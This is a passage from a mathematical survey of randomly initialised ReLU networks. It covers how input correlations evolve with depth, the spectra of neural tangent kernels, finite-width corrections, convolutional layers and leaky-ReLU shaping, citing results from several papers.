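| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 0.77% | 2.1% |
| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 0.28% | 1.5% |

The number of flips grew like m^0.48, close to the predicted square root. The kernel changed less than the bound allows, and the change shrank like m^(−0.75). A flip for one input matters only if the same unit is on for the other input, and flips in opposite directions can cancel. The experiment covers only a small problem and a single hidden layer, but it shows the kernel coming closer to staying fixed as the width grows.

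### Where the fixed kernel fails

Networks trained in practice often depart from this picture. Hayou and colleagues compared ordinary training on handwritten digits with "NTK training", which replaces the network by its linear approximation around the initial weights. Both methods learned with 30 layers and initialisation at the edge of chaos. With 300 layers, ordinary stochastic gradient descent still learned, but NTK training gave about 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten digits. The linear model is expected to fail when the kernel is nearly constant, so the real network must have learned through changes that the linear model leaves out.

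In shallower networks the difference can be modest. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* extends the NTK to convolutional networks. It reports that the kernel of an 11-layer network reaches 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), about 6 percentage points below the corresponding finite network trained without extras such as batch normalisation.

With a fixed kernel, a network can't learn which inputs to treat as similar. Real training does change those similarities, as it did for the photographs in Fernandez Sarmiento's network. St-Arnaud and colleagues describe a clearer example from Yang and Hu, who trained word representations and tested them on analogies. The infinitely wide NTK network scored close to zero because its hidden representations stayed random. A network whose weights and learning rates were scaled differently, so that its hidden units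 still change during training as the width grows, scored well above zero.

St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute that the NTK regime rules out such learning, because many tiny movements of single units can add up to a substantial movement of the whole layer. In a network with two hidden layers trained on text, the last hidden layer moved by an average distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, while the largest movement of any single unit was only 0.096 and 0.138 respectively. But the single-unit movement also rose with width, when in theory it should shrink, so the two widths are weak evidence about the infinite limit. Their supporting proposition, that inner products between hidden representations change during training, applies most clearly when the last hidden layer has finite width and only the others are infinite.

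The fixed kernel also requires the width to be much larger than the depth. In *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) study ReLU networks whose depth is comparable to their width. They find that at the edge of chaos, where He initialisation puts a ReLU network, the kernel varies between random draws of the weights, and this variation grows exponentially with depth. They also show that in such networks the kernel may stay constant during training only in the ordered phase.

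## Which functions a random ReLU network favours

Each draw of the initial weights gives a different function, and the correlation maps determine which functions are likely. The inputs here have length 1, and the ReLU network has no biases and a single linear output unit, scaled to variance 1. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and the covariance of two outputs is cₗ. A Gaussian random function is completely determined by its mean and covariance, so the iterated map determines the probability distribution over the functions the untrained network might compute.

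### Frequencies on the sphere

On a circle, every reasonable function is a sum of sine and cosine waves, and the frequency k of a wave is the number of times it repeats around the circle. Spherical harmonics are the equivalent of these waves on a sphere in any dimension. Harmonics of frequency 0 are constant, those of frequency 1 are linear functions such as a single input coordinate, and those of higher frequency change sign more often. In three dimensions there are 2k + 1 independent harmonics of frequency k, and in d dimensions their number grows like k^(d−2).

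The random function is a sum of harmonics with independent Gaussian coefficients. Because the covariance depends only on the angle between inputs, all harmonics of frequency k have the same coefficient variance, μₖ. μₖ is also an eigenvalue of the kernel, so averaging the kernel times a harmonic of frequency k over the sphere gives the same harmonic multiplied by μₖ. Multiplying μₖ by the number of harmonics of frequency k gives that frequency's share of the output variance.

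On the circle, one layer of step units, whose covariance is Σ, has a share of 4/(π²k²) at each odd frequency k, and one ReLU layer has a share of 8/(π²(k² − 1)²) at each even frequency k ≥ 2. The last column of the table comes from a numerical calculation with R(R(x)).

| Frequency | Σ, one layer | R, one layer | R, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40.5% | 57.2% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 50% | 32.9% |
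| 2 | 0 | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36% | 0.44% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0 | 0.11% |

### The gaps in a single layer

The zeros in the table follow from the power series. Σ contains only odd powers of x apart from the constant 1/2, and R contains only even powers apart from the term x/2. Replacing one input with its opposite changes the sign of odd powers and leaves even powers unchanged. It has the same effect on harmonics of odd and even frequency, so Σ has no even frequencies above 0 and R has no odd frequencies above 1.

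Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, attribute the gap in R to the activation function. ReLU is the sum of z/2 and |z|/2. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the z/2 terms add up to a linear function of the input and the |z|/2 terms to a function with equal values at opposite inputs, so no choice of weights can produce a wave of frequency 3.

A second layer adds the missing odd powers because R(x) contains 1/π and x/2 alongside its higher even powers. The next layer's quadratic term squares R(x), which multiplies x/2 by x²/(2π) and produces x³. A random bias has a similar effect because it replaces x with a weighted average of x and 1, and the fourth power of that average contains x³.

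For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, the neural tangent kernel is R(x) + xΣ(x), which lacks the same odd frequencies as R. Adding biases that start at zero doesn't change the initial random function, but training them adds Σ(x) to the kernel, which supplies the missing frequencies.

### How fast high frequencies fade

High frequencies lose weight at a rate that depends on how smooth the kernel is for nearly identical inputs. Near x = 1, the expansion of Σ contains a (1 − x)^(1/2) term and that of R a (1 − x)^(3/2) term. In the angle θ, these become |θ| and |θ|³, neither of which is smooth at θ = 0. When a smooth function is integrated against a fast wave, the positive and negative parts nearly cancel, so the high-frequency coefficients come from the point where smoothness fails. On the circle, the jump in the first derivative of |θ| gives coefficients proportional to k⁻² at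 frequency k, and the jump in the third derivative of |θ|³ gives k⁻⁴.

Bietti and Bach prove the general rule. If the non-smooth part of a kernel near x = 1 is proportional to (1 − x)^ν, with ν not a whole number, and the kernel is no rougher near x = −1, the eigenvalues fall like

μₖ ∝ k^(−d−2ν+1).

This gives k^(−d) for Σ and k^(−d−2) for R. The number of harmonics of degree k grows like k^(d−2), so the shares of variance fall like k⁻² and k⁻⁴ in every dimension. The non-smooth terms at x = 1 and x = −1 add for one parity of k and can cancel for the other, which again produces the single-layer gaps.

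Composition leaves the power 3/2 in place. Since R has slope 1 at x = 1, each layer passes on the existing non-smooth term and adds an equal one. With ε = 1 − x very small,

1 − cₗ ≈ ε − l·(2√2/(3π))·ε^(3/2).

Depth therefore multiplies the weight of very high frequencies by l without changing how it falls with k. For step units, depth does change how the weight falls with k, because every application of Σ takes another square root.

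| Kernel, l hidden layers | Leading non-smooth term | Decay of μₖ | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| R applied l times | l·ε^(3/2) | k^(−d−2) | factor grows like l |
| Neural tangent kernel | l(l + 1)·ε^(1/2) | k^(−d) | factor grows like l² |
| Σ applied l times | ε^(1/2^l) | k^(−d+1−2^(1−l)) | decay becomes slower |

### Deep equals shallow

Kernel regression penalises a function by the sum of its squared harmonic coefficients, each divided by the corresponding μₖ. If two kernels have eigenvalues of the same order, their penalties differ by at most a constant factor, so the same functions have a finite penalty under both. Bietti and Bach conclude that, once the gaps are filled, a deep fully connected ReLU network in the kernel regime can represent the same functions as a shallow one.

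They tested this with kernel regression on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. With one to four hidden layers, the kernel built from R reached test accuracies of 98.60%, 98.67%, 98.66% and 98.65%. They attribute the slightly lower accuracy with one layer to the missing frequencies. The neural tangent kernel's accuracy was between 98.46% and 98.53%.

Holzmüller and Schölpple extend the result to activation functions that are smooth everywhere except at zero. The decay depends on which derivative of the activation first jumps at zero. If it is the first or a higher derivative, the decay does not depend on depth. Polynomial activations are an exception, because a polynomial of degree m gives functions of degree up to m^l after l hidden layers.

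The decay also matters for training outside the kernel regime. *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2026) studies infinitely wide networks with one hidden ReLU layer whose weights move freely. It proves that if training starts close enough to a solution, the error falls at least as fast as a power law in time. In the paper's linearised model on a torus, the error at each frequency decays exponentially, but the rate falls towards zero as the frequency rises, so the total error follows a power law.

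### Targets that composition makes cheap

In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) study the drawbacks of this fixed decay. On the circle, the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel are of order D²/k², where D is the network's depth and k is the frequency. For depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10, they measured exponents of k between −1.980 and −1.989. The factor D² overstates how much depth helps with high frequencies, because the kernel's value for an input paired with itself also grows like D.

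Their main example is a sawtooth. Two ReLU units can make a tent, a function that rises in a straight line and then falls in one, and composing m copies of the tent gives a sawtooth with 2^(m−1) peaks. A network can represent this sawtooth with only a few units per layer, even though its frequency grows exponentially with m. They state that regression with the neural tangent kernel needs on the order of 4^m samples to learn it, while the best possible method needs at most about m⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

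The figure 4^m looks too high. The proof assumes that the error is at least proportional to the squared penalty norm of the target divided by the number of samples. Standard estimates for eigenvalues that fall like 1/k² give a required number of samples roughly proportional to the highest frequency, which is 2^m. The gap is exponential in either case.

Gradient descent does not necessarily close this gap. None of the trained networks recovered the sawtooth beyond about four levels, so the test of the network's advantage over the kernel used a different target: the product of four coordinates out of 30, each equal to +1 or −1. With 10,000 samples, the kernel's test error was 1.01, no better than always predicting zero, while a trained two-layer network's was 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. On smooth waves, the kernel did at least as well as the network.

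### The whole spectrum changes with depth

Eigenvalue decay describes only very high frequencies. In *Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues study all frequencies by treating the share of variance at each frequency k as a probability. They find three regimes, which depend on the slope of the correlation map at 1 and correspond to the ordered phase, the edge of chaos and the chaotic phase.

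| Regime | Slope at 1 | Random function as depth grows | Its gradient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-disorder | below 1 | tends to a constant | vanishes exponentially | Gaussian bump exp(−z²/2) |
| Sparse | exactly 1 | tends to a constant | keeps its typical size | ReLU |
| High-disorder | above 1 | does not become constant | grows exponentially | tanh |

They also list GELU as low-disorder, but direct calculation gives a slope of about 1.07, which makes it high-disorder, as Joudaki and Hofmann classify it.

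The simulations used inputs on a sphere in three dimensions and networks with 500 units per layer. The table gives the highest frequency needed to account for a given share of the variance.

| Hidden layers | ReLU, 99% | ReLU, 99.99% | 14·l^(1/3) | tanh, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 36 | 38 | 3 |
| 40 | 3 | 48 | 48 | 15 |
| 60 | 2 | 52 | 55 | 77 |
| 80 | 1 | 59 | 60 | 399 |

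At every depth, frequencies up to 4 account for 99% of the variance of a random ReLU function. Much of this comes from the constant component, frequency 0. Averaging the iterated map over the sphere shows that its share is 37.5% after one layer, about 95% after 20 and about 99.5% after 80. By this calculation, the constant alone passes 99% at 60 layers, so the simulated networks kept slightly more variation than the infinite-width formula predicts.

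The column for 99.99% shows why this result is compatible with Bietti and Bach's. According to their theorem, the share at a high frequency k is proportional to l/k⁴, so the total share above frequency K is proportional to l/K³. To keep that total at 0.01%, K must grow like the cube root of the depth. Starting from 14 for one layer, this rule predicts the simulated values to within three. Depth moves most of the variance to frequency 0 while slowly increasing the small amount at very high frequencies. The set of functions that kernel regression can represent depends only on how this high-frequency part decays.

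### Spikes or ripples

The slope at 1 also fixes an average over the spectrum. In three dimensions, the average of k(k + 1), weighted by each frequency's share of the variance, is twice the slope. For ReLU the slope is 1 at every depth, so this average is always 2. As the constant's share grows, the remaining variance must move to higher frequencies to keep this average at 2. Excluding the constant, the average is 3.2 after one layer, about 42 after 20 and about 380 after 80, which corresponds to typical frequencies of about 1, 6 and 19.

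Di Lillo and colleagues interpret this as a nearly constant function with isolated spikes, pointing to the moments of the frequency distribution above the second, which diverge for ReLU. These moments are already infinite for one layer, because the shares fall only like k⁻⁴, so they are not evidence that depth creates spikes. The fixed average of k(k + 1) is better evidence that fine detail survives. In the infinite-width limit, "ripples" describes this detail more accurately than "spikes", because the gradient at each input is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere on the sphere and at every depth. After 80 layers, the function typically differs from its average by only 0.07, yet it is as steep at an ordinary input as it was after one layer.

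Consistent with this, numerical experiments in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks* (2025) suggest that the number of critical points, such as peaks and troughs, diverges for ReLU.

In *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025) prove that the boundaries between positive and negative outputs on the ordinary sphere have an expected total length of 2π at every depth, the length of one great circle. A deep ReLU network usually has the same sign everywhere because the constant dominates, so the average length must come from the few draws in which the constant is close to zero and the boundary is long. With step units instead of ReLUs, the boundaries are fractal, with dimension 1.5 after one layer and 1.75 after two.

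### Simplicity before and after training

These results support the limited claim that an untrained ReLU network is much more likely to compute a function dominated by low frequencies than one that varies rapidly by a large amount. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves a related result for networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes. On average, a string differs from the nearest string in the other class by at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bits, which is about 13 for n = 10,000. If each string were labelled at random, almost every string would have a string in the other class one bit away.

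The square root can be explained by the largest output change that h bit flips can produce. Flipping h bits typically changes the output by about 2√(h/n), and there are roughly n^h ways to choose the bits. The largest of these Gaussian changes is about √(2h ln n) times the typical one, so it reaches the size of the output itself when h is of order √(n/ln n). The same scaling holds for other activation functions, so this form of simplicity is not specific to ReLU.

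*Neural Redshift* (2024) measured complexity by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility, and found that only ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth and weight size. In ReLU networks without bias terms, weight size makes no difference because it does not affect the angles between the inputs' representations.

However, a very deep network scores as simple mainly because its output is almost constant. If training shifts the output so that the constant cancels, the remaining function has a higher typical frequency in deeper networks.

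How much of the initial preference survives training has to be measured. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated the typical test accuracy among all settings of a small ReLU network's weights that fit the training images, with each weight restricted to +1 or −1, and compared it with the accuracy that gradient training reached. The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. With more data, a random network that fits the training images predicts almost as well as a trained one, which suggests that the architecture's own bias accounts for more of the accuracy.

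The training method also matters. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the size of the initial weights in image classifiers. With plain stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every version fitted at least 99.5% of the training images. The range was 4.3 percentage points with the Adam optimiser and zero with a well-tuned standard recipe. Training can therefore erase the effect of the initial weight size, but the architecture may still favour some functions over others.

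Training can also change the kernel itself. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) analyses one large gradient step in a network with one hidden layer, for a target that depends on a single direction in the input. After the step, the kernel is approximately the original one applied to inputs stretched along that direction. For ReLU this is still the arc-cosine kernel, but two inputs that differ along the target's direction now have a larger angle between them, and the eigenvalues of functions aligned with the target increase. The initial spectrum is the same for all directions, so predicting this change also requires the training data.

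## Where networks of finite width depart from the map

In a layer of finite width, the correlation between two inputs' ReLU outputs differs from R(x) by a random amount, and the next layer starts from this value instead of R(x).

### Random errors in one layer and in many

In a layer of n units, the error is proportional to 1/√n. *Differential Equation Scaling Limits of Shaped and Unshaped Neural Networks* (Li and Nica, 2023) gives a formula for its variance. For inputs 60 degrees apart, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.72/√n around the expected correlation of 0.609. With 100 units, the standard deviation is 0.072, or about 5 degrees, which is not much less than the 7.5-degree reduction in angle that R predicts. With 10,000 units, it is about half a degree.

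For similar inputs, the standard deviation of the error is about 2√2(1 − c)/√n, which is proportional to the gap 1 − c. In a layer of 100 units it is 28% of the gap, whereas R removes only 3% of a gap of 0.01. Errors from different layers are independent and partly cancel, but their combined effect still grows roughly like √l over l layers.

The lengths of the signals fluctuate too. Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, show that each layer multiplies a signal's squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. When the number of layers l is large, the logarithm of the product of these factors is close to Gaussian, with mean −5l/(2n) and variance 5l/n. In a network as deep as it is wide, the median squared length therefore falls to 8% of its starting value, while a few very large draws keep the average constant. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) tabulates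 the effect in narrow layers for an activation almost identical to ReLU. At width 10, He initialisation shrinks the length of a signal by about 15% per layer in a typical draw.

When layers differ in width, the sum of 1/width over all layers replaces l/n. One layer of 10 units therefore adds as much randomness as ten layers of 100 units each.

### Widths that guarantee a given accuracy

Daniely and colleagues prove how wide a ReLU network must be for its representations to match the infinite-width prediction. For any given pair of inputs, the inner product of the two representations is within ε of its predicted value with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is at least of order

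l²·log(l/δ)/ε²,

where l is the depth of a fully connected network. The theorem requires ε to be no larger than about 1/l, and it leaves the constant factor unspecified.

The l² comes from adding up the errors of the layers. The slope of R is Σ, which never exceeds 1, so later layers do not amplify an error made in an earlier one. If each of l layers contributes an error of at most ε/l, the total is at most ε, and keeping each layer's error to ε/l requires a width of about l²/ε². This estimate assumes that all the errors have the same sign. If they partly cancel, as independent errors do, a width proportional to l/ε² should be enough for a typical draw of the weights. For smooth, bounded activation functions, the corresponding theorem requires a width that grows exponentially with depth, but this is an upper bound, and such networks may need much less.

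The theorem bounds the absolute error, which is a weak guarantee for a deep network. After 100 layers, the correlation between two initially perpendicular inputs is 0.0036 below 1, so an error of 0.01 would be larger than this gap. Since the gap shrinks like 1/l² with depth l, the theorem guarantees an error smaller than the gap only at widths of order l⁶.

In a companion to their paper on the spectrum of the neural tangent kernel, Terjék and González-Sánchez bound the kernel's distance from its infinite-width limit. They let the widths grow quadratically with depth, so that hidden layer k has k²m units for some base width m. For a network of depth l with one output, the kernel matrix then differs from its limit by at most order l/√m, up to logarithmic factors, with a probability that approaches 1 as m grows. The largest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix also grows in proportion to l, so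 the error relative to it is about 1/√m at any depth. The other eigenvalues are smaller by a factor of about n/3, where n is the number of training inputs, so the bound guarantees a small error relative to them only if m is much larger than n².

This is a large improvement on a 2024 result by Xu and Zhu, which required a width of order e^((l−1)²), or about nine million for five layers. Terjék and González-Sánchez also avoid the usual assumption that the backward-pass weights are independent of the forward pass, and prove that the error from this assumption shrinks like 1/m.

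They argue that quadratic growth is necessary as well as sufficient. Whether it is necessary may depend on how the errors are added. If layer k has width k²m, the sum of 1/√width over the first l layers grows only like ln l. Growth this slow is needed for a proof that allows all errors to point the same way. If the errors are independent, their variances add instead, and the sum of 1/width grows like ln l even when the widths increase only in proportion to k.

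### Jakub and Nica's update for the angle

Jakub and Nica calculate the distribution of the angle after each layer, including the random part that R leaves out. They track ln sin²θ instead of θ or cos θ. When θ is small, each layer changes it by a random percentage, so the fluctuations of θ shrink to zero with θ, while those of ln sin²θ stay the same size. The logarithm also has no lower bound, so a Gaussian approximation suits it better than cos θ, whose values cluster near their maximum of 1.

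The choice helps with the algebra as well. Let p and q be the output vectors for the two inputs, and θ′ the angle between them. The squared area of the parallelogram they span is

‖p‖²‖q‖² sin²θ′ = Σ (pᵢqⱼ − pⱼqᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of units i < j. Taking logarithms splits ln sin²θ′ into the log of this sum minus the log of the product of squared lengths. For a random quantity X that stays close to its mean,

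E[ln X] ≈ ln E[X] − Var(X)/(2E[X]²),

so the calculation needs only the means and variances of the two terms.

Both terms are sums of products of ReLU outputs, so their means and variances depend on the mixed moments Jₐ,ᵦ, the averages of φ(U)ᵃφ(V)ᵇ introduced with the arc-cosine family. After scaling, the squared area has mean (1 − 1/n)(1 − R(cos θ)²), which is the infinite-width value of sin²θ′ reduced by a factor of 1 − 1/n. The variances also involve J₂,₂ and

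J₃,₁ = [3(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ cos²θ + 2 sin θ]/(2π).

For small angles and wide layers, the result simplifies to

E[ln sin²θₗ₊₁] ≈ ln sin²θₗ − (2/(3π))θₗ − 2/n,

with a variance of about 8/n. The loss of (2/(3π))θ is the infinite-width effect, equivalent to θ′ ≈ θ − θ²/(3π). The loss of 2/n and the variance exist only at finite width.

Both finite-width numbers can be explained geometrically. When two inputs a and b are almost parallel, nearly all their gates agree, and about k = n/2 units are on for both. On these units the layer is linear. Up to scaling, b is a plus a short step perpendicular to it. The layer turns a into a vector of k random numbers and the step into a second, independent vector. Only the part of the second vector that is perpendicular to the first affects the angle, and this part has k − 1 dimensions. The ratio θ′²/θ² is therefore a sum of k − 1 squared Gaussians divided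 by an independent sum of k squared Gaussians. The logarithm of each sum has a variance of about 2/k, so the logarithm of the ratio has a variance of about 4/k = 8/n. The missing dimension lowers the average of this logarithm by about 1/k = 2/n.

### Depth relative to width

The two losses are equal when (2/(3π))θ = 2/n, that is, at

θ = 3π/n.

Under the infinite-width law θₗ ≈ 3π/l, the angle reaches 3π/n at layer n. Before then, the loss from R dominates and the angle falls like 1/l. Afterwards, the loss of 2/n dominates. Because this loss is the same at every layer, the angle falls exponentially and is multiplied by about e^(−1/n) per layer.

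Treating the layer number as continuous and ignoring the random part gives a formula for the whole range. For inputs that start far apart,

θₗ ≈ 3π/(n(e^(l/n) − 1)).

According to this formula, the two losses become equal slightly earlier, at l = n ln 2 ≈ 0.69n. The table compares the formula with 3π/l. The last column gives the typical factor by which individual networks differ from it, calculated by treating the random deviations as small.

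| Depth ÷ width | Angle relative to 3π/l | Typical factor between draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 10 |

R predicted the average correlation between photographs well in Fernandez Sarmiento's network, where they passed through 12 layers of 256 units. The ratio of depth to width is 0.05, so the formula lowers the angle by only about 2%. In networks of this shape, R predicts the average over many pairs well.

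### A test on 5,000 random networks

Jakub and Nica checked the update by simulating 5,000 random networks with 256 units per layer, using two inputs at an angle of 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees). They compared the simulated distribution of ln sin²θ with their Gaussian prediction. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is sensitive to any difference between two distributions, detected none at layer 1 (p = 0.987) or layer 30 (p = 0.186). With 5,000 networks, the test would probably have detected a large difference.

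At layer 30, the infinite-width map R gives an angle of about 0.076 radians, and the finite-width update gives a typical value of about 0.068. This shift is small compared with the variation between networks. According to the update, about two thirds of networks should have angles between 0.045 and 0.104 radians, and nearly a fifth should end up with a wider angle than they started with, whereas R predicts the same narrowing in every network.

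### Networks as deep as they are wide

Li and colleagues simulated plain ReLU networks with 150 layers of 150 units, taking 8,192 samples with a starting correlation of 0.3. The median correlation approached 1 faster than R predicts. Applying R 150 times leaves a gap (1 − c) of about 0.0017, while Jakub and Nica's update gives a typical gap of roughly 0.0005. The gaps varied widely between samples, and Li and colleagues' plot of ln(1 − c) at the last layer covers values from about −16 to −4, or gaps from about one ten-millionth to 0.02.

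One explanation for the faster approach to 1 is that a random error can push the correlation up or down, but once the correlation is close to 1, later errors are too small to move it far.

For very similar inputs, finite width contributes a factor of about 1 + 2/n per layer to the average of 1 − c over draws, but about 1 − 2/n to the median. The average alone would suggest that finite width helps to keep inputs apart, although in a typical deep network it brings them together. Training starts from a single draw, so the median and the spread are a better guide than the average.

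Li and Nica describe the whole distribution in the limit where depth and width grow together. They multiply the gap by l², which cancels its infinite-width decay, and follow r = ln(l²(1 − c)) as a function of t = l/n:

dr = [(2/t)(1 − (√2/(3π))·e^(r/2)) − 2] dt + 2√2 dB,

where dB is a Gaussian increment with variance dt. The term in 2/t pulls r towards its infinite-width value, ln(9π²/2) ≈ 3.8. This pull weakens with depth, while the constant −2 and the noise, which correspond to Jakub and Nica's 2/n and 8/n, keep acting at full strength. The pull is infinite at t = 0, so the theorem holds only from some positive t onwards and does not fix a starting value, though in simulations the choice made little difference. The paper also prints an equation for l²(1 − c) itself, in which the finite-width drift has the wrong sign. The logarithmic version above agrees with Jakub and Nica.

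The spread also changes the distribution of the network's outputs. For fixed hidden weights, the output is Gaussian over draws of the last layer's weights, with a variance that depends on the random length of the last hidden representation. Over draws of all the weights, the output is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, and extreme values are more common than in a single Gaussian. The kurtosis, which is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, measures this effect. It is 3 for a Gaussian and 3(1 + 5/n)ˡ for these networks, which gives 4.9 for ten layers of 100 units and more than 400 when depth equals width. Because the outputs are not Gaussian, a kernel no longer determines the distribution of the network's functions. These results assume Gaussian weights. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) describes the joint limit of depth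 and width as largely open.

### Predicted angles and accuracy after training

Jakub and Nica also tested whether the angle at initialisation predicts how well a network learns. For 45 fully connected architectures with different depths and widths, they predicted the final angle between two initially perpendicular inputs by applying their formula for the mean of ln sin²θ layer by layer. They then trained each architecture ten times on each of the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, architectures with smaller predicted angles tended to have lower test accuracy.

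A collapse of the angles could plausibly cause this. Nachum, Hązła and colleagues point out in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (2022) that the gradient for a unit's weights is proportional to the output of the layer below. If that output points in nearly the same direction for every input, all training examples move the weights along nearly the same line, and the unit can hardly learn to tell the inputs apart.

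The experiment shows only an association, though. Architectures with small predicted angles are deep, narrow or both. Narrow networks have fewer parameters, and their signal lengths fluctuate more, and either could lower accuracy regardless of the angle. Training lasted one epoch, a single pass through the data, so a low score may reflect slow learning rather than a worse final accuracy. Jakub and Nica propose the angle as a quick way to screen out poor architectures before training, and an association is enough for that. Their formula is more useful here than R, which gives every architecture of the same depth the same final angle. Testing whether the angle itself matters would require changing it while keeping the depth and width fixed.

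### Convolutional layers

In convolutional layers, R can fail even with unlimited width, because it describes pairs of small image patches, not pairs of whole images. Nachum and colleagues show that the expected similarity of the outputs is a weighted sum of R(xₚ), where xₚ is the cosine between the two images' patches at position p. The weights are proportional to the product of the two patches' lengths. Two pairs of images with the same overall similarity x can therefore come out differently, within the bounds

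max(x, 0) ≤ output similarity ≤ (1 + x)/2.

The lower bound holds because R(x) is never below x or 0. R is also convex, so it never exceeds the straight line from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, which gives the upper bound.

For images 60 degrees apart, the output similarity in a convolutional layer can be anything from 0.5 to 0.75, compared with 0.609 in a fully connected layer. For example, suppose each filter covers a single pixel and the two images are (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5). The second pixel has opposite signs in the two images, so no filter gives a positive output there for both, and the similarity rises to 0.75. If no pixel has opposite signs in the two images, the similarity stays at 0.5.

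Nachum and colleagues measured the effect in one layer of 100 random filters, with 200 random pairs of images from each source. For images of independent Gaussian noise, the output similarity followed R, as the theory predicts. Pairs from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST almost kept their original similarity, and a straight line fitted to output similarity against input similarity had a slope of about 0.97.

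Natural images behave differently because they contain large areas of nearly uniform brightness, where all the pixels in a patch are nearly equal. If both images are bright there, their patches point in the same direction and R leaves the cosine at 1. If one of them is black, its patch has length zero and contributes nothing. Only patches that cross an edge bring the images closer together. For black-and-white images, Nachum and colleagues prove that the change in similarity is at most proportional to the number of positions near a shared edge.

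Colour could undo this, because a pure red image and a pure green one are perpendicular, and their similarity after the layer is 1/π, the same as in a fully connected layer. In practice, though, the red, green and blue channels of a photograph are nearly copies of one another. The average angle between two channels was about 12.5 degrees over 10,000 ImageNet images.

These measurements use raw images and a single layer. Nachum and colleagues note that subtracting the mean and rescaling, which most training pipelines do, makes the similarity rise more sharply. Subtracting the mean makes dark areas negative, so a uniform patch can have opposite signs in the two images. In a deep convolutional network, the similarity still rises with every further layer, at a rate that depends on the images.

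## Changing the map: leaky ReLU, biases, skip connections and other activations

The map R describes networks with ReLU units, He initialisation and no skip connections. Changing any of these features changes the map, and some changes let a deep network keep different inputs distinguishable.

### Leaky ReLU and the absolute value

The activation functions φ(s) = as + b|s| include ReLU (a = b = 1/2), the absolute value (a = 0) and leaky ReLUs. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a slope α instead of replacing them with zero, so a = (1 + α)/2 and b = (1 − α)/2.

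To find the map, average φ(U)φ(V) over Gaussian U and V with correlation x. The cross terms vanish because s changes sign with its argument and |s| does not. The linear part contributes a²x and the absolute value contributes b²·(2/π)(√(1 − x²) + x arcsin x). Terjék and González-Sánchez divide the sum by a² + b², write Δ = b²/(a² + b²), and obtain

x + (2Δ/π)(√(1 − x²) − x arccos x).

For ReLU, Δ = 1/2 and this map is R. For any Δ, it equals (1 − 2Δ)x + 2ΔR(x). A leaky ReLU with α between 0 and 1 therefore maps a correlation x to a weighted average of x and R(x), where R(x) has weight 2Δ = (1 − α)²/(1 + α²).

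The slope of the map is 1 − 2Δθ/π, so it is 1 at θ = 0 for every Δ. All these activations are at the edge of chaos when the weight variance is 1/((a² + b²)n), which keeps the signal's size constant. Near correlation 1, each layer removes 2Δ times as much of the gap as a ReLU layer does. Repeating the earlier calculation with this factor gives

1 − cₗ ≈ 9π²/(8Δ²l²).

With Δ = 1/2, this is the ReLU law, 9π²/(2l²). For large l, l layers of another activation in this family bring inputs together about as much as 2Δl layers of ReLU.

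| Activation | 2Δ | ReLU layers equivalent to 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 2 | 200 |
| ReLU | 1 | 100 |
| Leaky ReLU, α = 0.01 | 0.98 | 98 |
| Leaky ReLU, α = 0.25 | 0.53 | 53 |
| Leaky ReLU, α = 0.5 | 0.20 | 20 |

The common choice α = 0.01 barely changes the map. The absolute value is the worst in the family at keeping inputs apart, since it also gives opposite inputs identical outputs.

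### Matching the slope to the depth

A fixed α below 1 only delays the collapse. To prevent it, Δ has to shrink as the network gets deeper. Each layer raises the correlation c by 2Δ·R(−c), so in a network of L layers we can set 2Δ = T/L for some constant T. As L grows, the steps become smaller in proportion to their number, and the correlation follows the differential equation

dc/dt = R(−c), from t = 0 to t = T.

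Different starting correlations then lead to different final ones, however deep the network is. Choosing activation functions in this way is called shaping.

*Deep Learning without Shortcuts* does this for leaky ReLUs by choosing the slope α so that two perpendicular inputs have a chosen cosine η, usually 0.9 or 0.95, after the last layer. To find α numerically, one applies the map once per layer and adjusts α until the result equals η. By direct calculation, η = 0.9 requires α ≈ 0.43 for 50 layers, 0.57 for 100 and 0.84 for 1,000.

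An ordinary ReLU network reaches these two cosines after about 12 and 21 layers, so shaping gives a network of any depth roughly the same correlation map at initialization as a ReLU network with 12 to 21 layers. This map still compresses correlations considerably. With η = 0.9, a deep shaped network maps all correlations into the interval from about 0.88 to 1, compared with 0.987 to 1 for 50 layers of ReLU.

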